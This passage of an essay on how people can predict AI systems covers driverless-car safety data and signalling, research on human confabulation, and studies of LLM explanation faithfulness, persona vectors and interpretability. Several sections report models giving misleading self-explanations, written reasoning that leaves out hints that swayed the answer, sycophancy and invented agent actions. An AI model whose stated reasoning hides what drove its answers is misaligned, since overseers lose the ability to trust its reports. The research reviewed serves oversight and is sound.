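Drivers also rely on conventions, but people usually judge a driverless car first by whether it crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers in the same four cities. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles driven by people from 2021 to 2024.

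People report only about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they counted only those, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles.

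Waymo (2026) has published newer figures, covering more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. They compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. The table also includes the number of crashes avoided, as reported by the trade newsletter EVwire, and the number of Waymo crashes these figures imply.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Implied Waymo crashes |
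|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 45 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 155 |

The first reduction is the largest but depends on very few crashes, so a handful more would change it noticeably. The IIHS study is independent, but it also relies on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Both comparisons use ordinary human driving as the baseline, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

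### Signals between road users

Bailey considers the passenger's perspective, but most of the people who have to predict what a driverless car will do are outside it. In 2023, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published a study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. They found that the cars had particular trouble deciding when to yield and recognising when someone was yielding to them.

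The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) gives the example of a family of four standing at the kerb on a residential street. As a self-driving car slows down, the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross, the car moves forward, and they have to jump back onto the pavement. A passenger rolls down the window and apologises, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

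The car missed the family's signal and also gave a misleading one. When a car stops and waits, people at the kerb assume it is letting them cross, even if its software stopped it for another reason.

In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) writes that the cars' most common response to anything unusual was to halt, even when another driver was slow to enter a junction or a traffic cone was slightly out of place. People can usually resolve such situations with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown thinks they can do this partly because they have trained their sight since childhood and count on others to see things the same way. A self-driving system may classify both someone running for a bus and someone marching in a demonstration simply as "pedestrians".

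The videos give some support to this concrete version of Bailey's claim about shared experience. But they can't show how often these failures happen, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload. They are also several years old, and Waymo now retrains its software partly on feedback from riders and communities. Its cars may have become better at yielding, though crash figures wouldn't show whether they have.

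A car can therefore have a good safety record and still be hard for people to understand. Waymo's figures include some of the harm this might cause, because they count crashes regardless of fault, including those where a driver runs into the back of a Waymo car that has stopped for no obvious reason. The low totals suggest that such misunderstandings don't often injure people in collisions with Waymo's cars. The figures leave out delayed fire engines, frightened families and crashes between other vehicles trying to get around a stopped car.

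A car sometimes has to understand people to be safe. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to avoid causing further danger. Brown points out that a human driver would know the person hadn't disappeared. California suspended Cruise's licence after the incident.

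Brown and his colleagues suggest using movement to make self-driving cars easier to understand. They identify five basic elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers leave a gap to offer another car a place, and edge forward to ask for a turn. Once researchers had described these signals in enough detail, engineers could build them into a car's driving without giving it anything like human social experience.

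Being easy to predict can also cause problems. If a car always gives way, pedestrians may learn that they can step in front of it, and on a busy street it might hardly move. Human drivers avoid this partly because pedestrians can't be certain they will stop. A car that sometimes took its turn would get through traffic more easily, but it would have to make clear when it wasn't going to give way.

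### From conventions to goals

In Overcooked and Diplomacy, records of human play supplied much of what the agents lacked, where those records covered the situations players faced. In Hanabi, a programmer's rules or a page of written conventions could supply it instead. None of these agents had a human upbringing, so people can share a convention with a machine that learned it without one. Driving is harder to judge, because companies combine human data with simulation and hand-written rules, and the crash and video studies don't separate the effects of each.

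Partners need to agree on a goal as well as on conventions for reaching it. In the simplest Overcooked kitchens, everyone makes onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes and considered a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with many artificial partners, but no human data, ignored this preference and put onions in the same pots, which made soups that were worth nothing.

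That kitchen had only two main ingredients. The agents in the games could also practise the same task thousands of times, and the rules limited them to a few legal moves. A language model that works as an open-ended agent may have to infer what someone wants from a far larger range of possibilities, with no score to show that it has guessed wrong. For example, someone who asks it to tidy up her files may want to keep an old letter that looks like rubbish.

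The games also left little room for dishonesty. Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi win or lose together, so neither gains by misleading the other. Players in no-press Diplomacy can betray an ally, but they can't make promises in words. An agent that negotiates by email for its user can make promises and betray people, and skill at anticipating people would make it better at both.

Driving is closer to ordinary life, but it still has unusually clear standards. Traffic law covers much of what a car should do, nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, and self-driving cars can be compared with billions of miles of human driving. Nobody has a similar record of how often human assistants delete the wrong file or misread what their employers want, so even a long list of an AI agent's mistakes would be hard to compare with a person's.

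## Predicting a system from its explanations and its internal workings

An observer who lacks a long record of an AI agent's mistakes could still ask the agent why it did something, or examine its internal workings. Bailey argues in his essay that human drivers can explain their choices, but that AI systems can't explain theirs and nobody can find the reasons in their parameters. Researchers have tested each of these claims, including the one about people.

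### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12% picked the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference when the researchers suggested it.

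The shoppers were presumably sincere. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what produces their choices, so they infer a likely cause from general ideas about why people do things. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only heard about the situation guessed the same causes the participants reported, so a listener could have learned little from those participants' explanations beyond what they could have guessed.

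In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they call choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces, pointed to the one they found more attractive, then received the photograph and explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing.

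Hall and Johansson later tried this with moral opinions, which are closer to Bailey's example. A trick questionnaire reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

These experiments involve subtle influences or low stakes, and people probably explain deliberate plans much better. If Nora tells her manager about the mistake and says she spoke up because she had promised to, she is probably right. Bailey's driver has only a moment to react, so he might honestly give a reason that didn't cause the swerve. His explanation is useful for prediction if it helps people anticipate what he will do next time, and researchers can test AI explanations by the same standard.

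### Simulatability

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a system will do on new inputs. In a typical experiment, the observer sees the system's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one. The observer then reads the system's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. Suppose a language model says that a 65-year-old has heart disease, and the new question describes a patient identical except for being 45. An observer who reads that the patient's age was decisive has good reason to expect a different answer.

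In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions on matters such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, or whom a car should hit. The questions in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five language models acted as the observers.

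An observer who is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.50% without explanations to 82.05% with them. They gained 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, a normalized gain of 34.7%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

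All 18 models had gains, ranging from 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but among the proprietary models, greater size didn't clearly help. No observer could have reached 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3 32B, always predicting its most likely answer would have given a gain of about 78%, compared with the actual 36%. The researchers saw no explanation that mentioned this kind of uncertainty.

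They also ran a test much like the one with Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 or Gemini 3, that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Models therefore seem to have some self-knowledge that an outsider lacks, but most of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation.

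Some of the benefit may also have come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

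Explanations may help people less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, the original question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the new one is whether it could outrun a sports car. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, about 5% of the possible improvement. With about 700 predictions in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

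Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question. They helped little when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover, and a persuasive detail could mislead people. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't show whether it would.

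Explanations helped the language models in Hong and Roth's study far more, raising accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger observer and 30 for a weaker one. These observers could decline to guess, which may explain part of the difference. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test. This limits what the larger study can show about human users.

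Both studies found that explanations help language models predict one another, that weaker observers benefit more, and that some explanations mislead. The results for people are less encouraging, but they come from a small study of an old model, and newer models' explanations might help people more. The increase in confidence fits Schuff and colleagues' earlier finding that explanations changed how well people felt they could predict a program without making their predictions more accurate. Likewise, a passenger who hears a good explanation after a crash might greatly overestimate how well she can predict the car.

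### Influences missing from explanations

In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

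The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and 6% to 9% of those from the newer proprietary models they list. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The misleading explanations therefore don't seem to have been mainly a cover for prejudice. The models may have been poor at describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

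Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. For several small models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. Bailey's example is also a moral dilemma about a car, a kind of case in which AI explanations are especially poor guides. But people's reasons for their moral opinions can also be unreliable, as the trick questionnaire showed.

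Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

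Those models are now old, and newer models are harder to study in this way because hints sway them less often. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of whether its models' reasoning was faithful. Mayne and colleagues offer their measure as a replacement because it doesn't depend on tricking the model. For the Qwen 3 models, they found that the written reasoning helped observers less than the explanations did. The reasoning was more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

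An average gain also can't rule out rare but serious deception. The models in these experiments had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, but other models might. Evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes is therefore valuable.

### Persona vectors

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training, the activations change with every input. Researchers can use them to measure traits such as empathy.

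Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, computed persona vectors for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. The model answered 40 questions under each instruction, including how it would support a friend who had lost a job. Another language model checked that the answers showed the intended trait. The persona vector for this pair is the average of the activations from the compassionate answers minus the average from the detached ones.

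Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands. If they average (5, 6) in compassionate answers and (2, 2) in detached ones, the persona vector is (3, 4). To forecast how a chatbot will behave, researchers take the activations at the end of its instructions and measure how far they point in the vector's direction:

score = (activations · persona vector) / length of persona vector

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, so activations of (2, 1) give a score of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 2, which predicts an empathetic chatbot. Activations of (−1, −2) give −2.2, which predicts a cold one.

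Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports tests of this method on two other small models, mainly for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations made the model show that trait. The "evil" vector also tended to become active before the model gave an evil answer, so an observer with access to the activations could have had some warning.

Anthropic's researchers also used the vectors to forecast how training would change a model. They measured how strongly each training example activated a vector, then trained the model on the examples with the highest or lowest values. Examples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector made the model more sycophantic. Some of these examples, such as requests for romantic role-play, looked harmless, and a language model that checked the data had missed them.

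Persona vectors can reveal effects that someone using the persona selection model would probably miss, since few people would expect romantic role-play to make a chatbot flatter its users about other things. But someone has to name a trait before computing its vector. A developer who hadn't considered that an adviser might give harmful advice after being insulted would have had no reason to build a vector for that trait.

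### Showing people a chatbot's internal scores

Karny and colleagues also tested whether persona vectors could help ordinary users. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and to predict how strongly it would show various traits. The participants' predictions differed significantly from the model's internal scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than its scores indicated.

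Participants' predictions were positively correlated with the chatbots' scores for every trait, so someone who expected more empathy than another participant usually had a chatbot with a higher empathy score. Their mistakes were in the level they predicted. These are harder to interpret because a top score meant that a chatbot was as empathetic as the most extreme instructions the researchers had generated, and a participant who gave hers 8 out of 10 may have had a different scale in mind.

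The scores were also only forecasts of behaviour. In a check with artificial instructions, the intended strength of a trait explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 56% or 57% for sycophancy and 34% for making things up. The researchers didn't compare participants' predictions with what the chatbots later said, so some participants may have predicted their chatbots' behaviour better than the scores did.

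After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's scores. Everyone then talked to their chatbot for up to ten minutes and could revise its instructions. People who saw the chart rated it very helpful, but they revised their instructions no more than the others did, their chatbots ended up with similar scores, and they felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour.

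They did trust their chatbots slightly more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. This difference was barely statistically significant and was one of ten comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a real increase might not be an improvement, because calibrated trust should depend on what a chatbot can do, and the two groups' chatbots were much alike. The chart might have given users good reason to trust their chatbots more, but the study didn't test whether it made their predictions more accurate.

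Participants may have needed more than ten minutes and a harder task to find the chart useful. One participant noticed that her chatbot scored low on honesty even though she had asked for honesty, and the chatbot then gave her false information. With more time, she might have learned to act on that kind of warning.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar inputs

Observers most need help predicting a system in situations that its record doesn't cover. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a simple version of this problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small networks to say whether strings of brackets were acceptable. A network could learn to check only that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or also that the brackets were properly nested. The string "(())" passes both tests, while "())(" passes only the first.

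During training, every string either passed both tests or failed both. The networks classified these strings almost perfectly, so nobody could tell from their record which rule they had learned. The medical AI's record was ambiguous in the same way. On strings like "())(", some networks consistently applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few applied a much cruder third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket, although they didn't use this rule on familiar strings.

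Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to compare the networks' attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In some networks, attention picked out the places where brackets had closed too early. These networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. A similar clue helped predict the behavior of 79 small language models that had learned to turn English sentences into questions.

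However, most of these attention patterns didn't make the networks follow the nesting rule. When the researchers removed the most common kind, the networks applied the rule more often. The pattern indicated which rule a network had learned, but it interfered with the network's use of that rule. Geneticists have similarly linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers, but they don't think the hair itself affects the drug.

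*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had more success with features that do cause a model's answers. The researchers tried to predict whether a language model, mainly Llama 3 8B, would answer correctly after they changed an irrelevant detail in a question. In one task, the model must determine whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier research had found where the network represents the comparison with each limit.

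To forecast the answer to a new question, the researchers copied this internal result into other questions that the model had answered correctly and checked whether the model's output changed as it should. If it consistently did, the model had probably compared the prices properly and would probably answer the new question correctly.

The table compares this method with two others on the price task. The scores measure discrimination, as in the tests of AI agents' confidence, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

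| Basis for the forecast | Familiar questions | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave its own words | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on activations at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Copying the internal comparison into other questions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The classifier was the best of the three on familiar questions but lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. Someone who had tested it only on dollars would have trusted it far too much. Across five tasks and ten kinds of change, the copying method did best in eight cases. Its advantage was smaller on exam questions from many subjects, where researchers know little about how the model finds its answers.

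Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict what it will do. The bracket network results are compatible with this because Li and colleagues were studying something different. They compared many networks to see which rule each had learned, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal that. Huang's team wanted to know whether one model would get a particular question right, which depends on whether it is using the right method at that moment.

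The researchers in both studies also had unusual advantages. Li's team knew in advance which two rules the networks might learn and could train hundreds of similar networks to find a pattern. Huang's team relied on other people's work to find the relevant part of the network, and forecast only whether an answer would be correct. Someone who wants to know what a new AI agent will do with her email normally lacks these advantages.

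*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to forecast whether a model that has solved an advanced mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time. The margins of error were large, so the classifier may be little better than guessing.

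### Web actions that don't exist

An agent that uses websites has to choose among the buttons, links and text boxes on a page. In Aghzal, Geva and colleagues' *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5 7B received a list of the available actions at each step, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options.

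Before the model had written anything, a simple classifier could often predict from the model's activations that it would invent an action. The classifier's discrimination score was 0.80. The researchers then altered the activations shortly before the model named its target. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, invented actions would fall from 326 to about 96 per thousand.

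This result is useful, but when Aghzal and colleagues gave the model the same actions as a numbered list instead of in a data format called JSON, the classifier became much less accurate and the correction lost much of its effect. The original signal apparently depended partly on how the list was formatted.

The researchers also couldn't explain why the model invented actions. They adjusted many combinations of the network's parts, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. The cause seemed to be spread across the network and to vary from case to case. For instance, in about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same target and could recover it from its history even when the researchers scrambled the current list.

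An agent's situation also changes after every action, which makes fair comparisons hard. When the researchers removed the model's chosen action from its list, it invented one only 38% of the time, and the rest of its task then went differently. In Bailey's terms, they could predict part of a bad decision and often prevent it without being able to explain it.

### Inspection instead of likeness

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can do rough equivalents of three things that Sam can't do with Nora: measure her brain on Thursday to find out whether she will speak on Friday, rerun Friday with one of her beliefs changed, and estimate how a new job will alter her character before she takes it. They don't have to resemble the model or share any experience with it, so inspection is another counterexample to Bailey's unstated premise that prediction requires shared experience.

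For now, though, likeness allows predictions in far more situations than inspection does. Sam can form some expectation about Nora within seconds and without equipment, even in a situation he has never considered. By inspecting models, researchers have mostly answered single questions chosen in advance, about small models doing narrow tasks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

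Interpretations of a network can also fail for the same reason as inferences from a track record. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation system whose training text mentions only male doctors. A researcher finds a part of the network that becomes active whenever the text mentions a doctor. That part might represent doctors or men, and no example from the training text could show which. To find out, the researcher would have to try a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

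Lee and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to control a model's refusals in chats but didn't work the same way on ordinary web text. They argue that a claim about a model's internal workings should make predictions that could turn out wrong, and should hold up when others repeat the test on new kinds of input, a standard many current claims don't meet.

People can also be misled when they predict others by their likeness to themselves, as when they assume that others know what they know. But they have had a lifetime to learn when this works, and they have hardly any experience of relying on persona scores. For now, inspection may be most useful as an alarm for a specific, known failure, such as an agent inventing actions. Even an alarm that misses some cases could make an agent stop and ask its user before it clicks anything.

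Using such an alarm requires access to the model. Leila can't inspect a chatbot if the company keeps its parameters private, and she wouldn't know how to read them even if they were public. She would need the company or an outside inspector to run the checks, repeat them after each update and report the results honestly.
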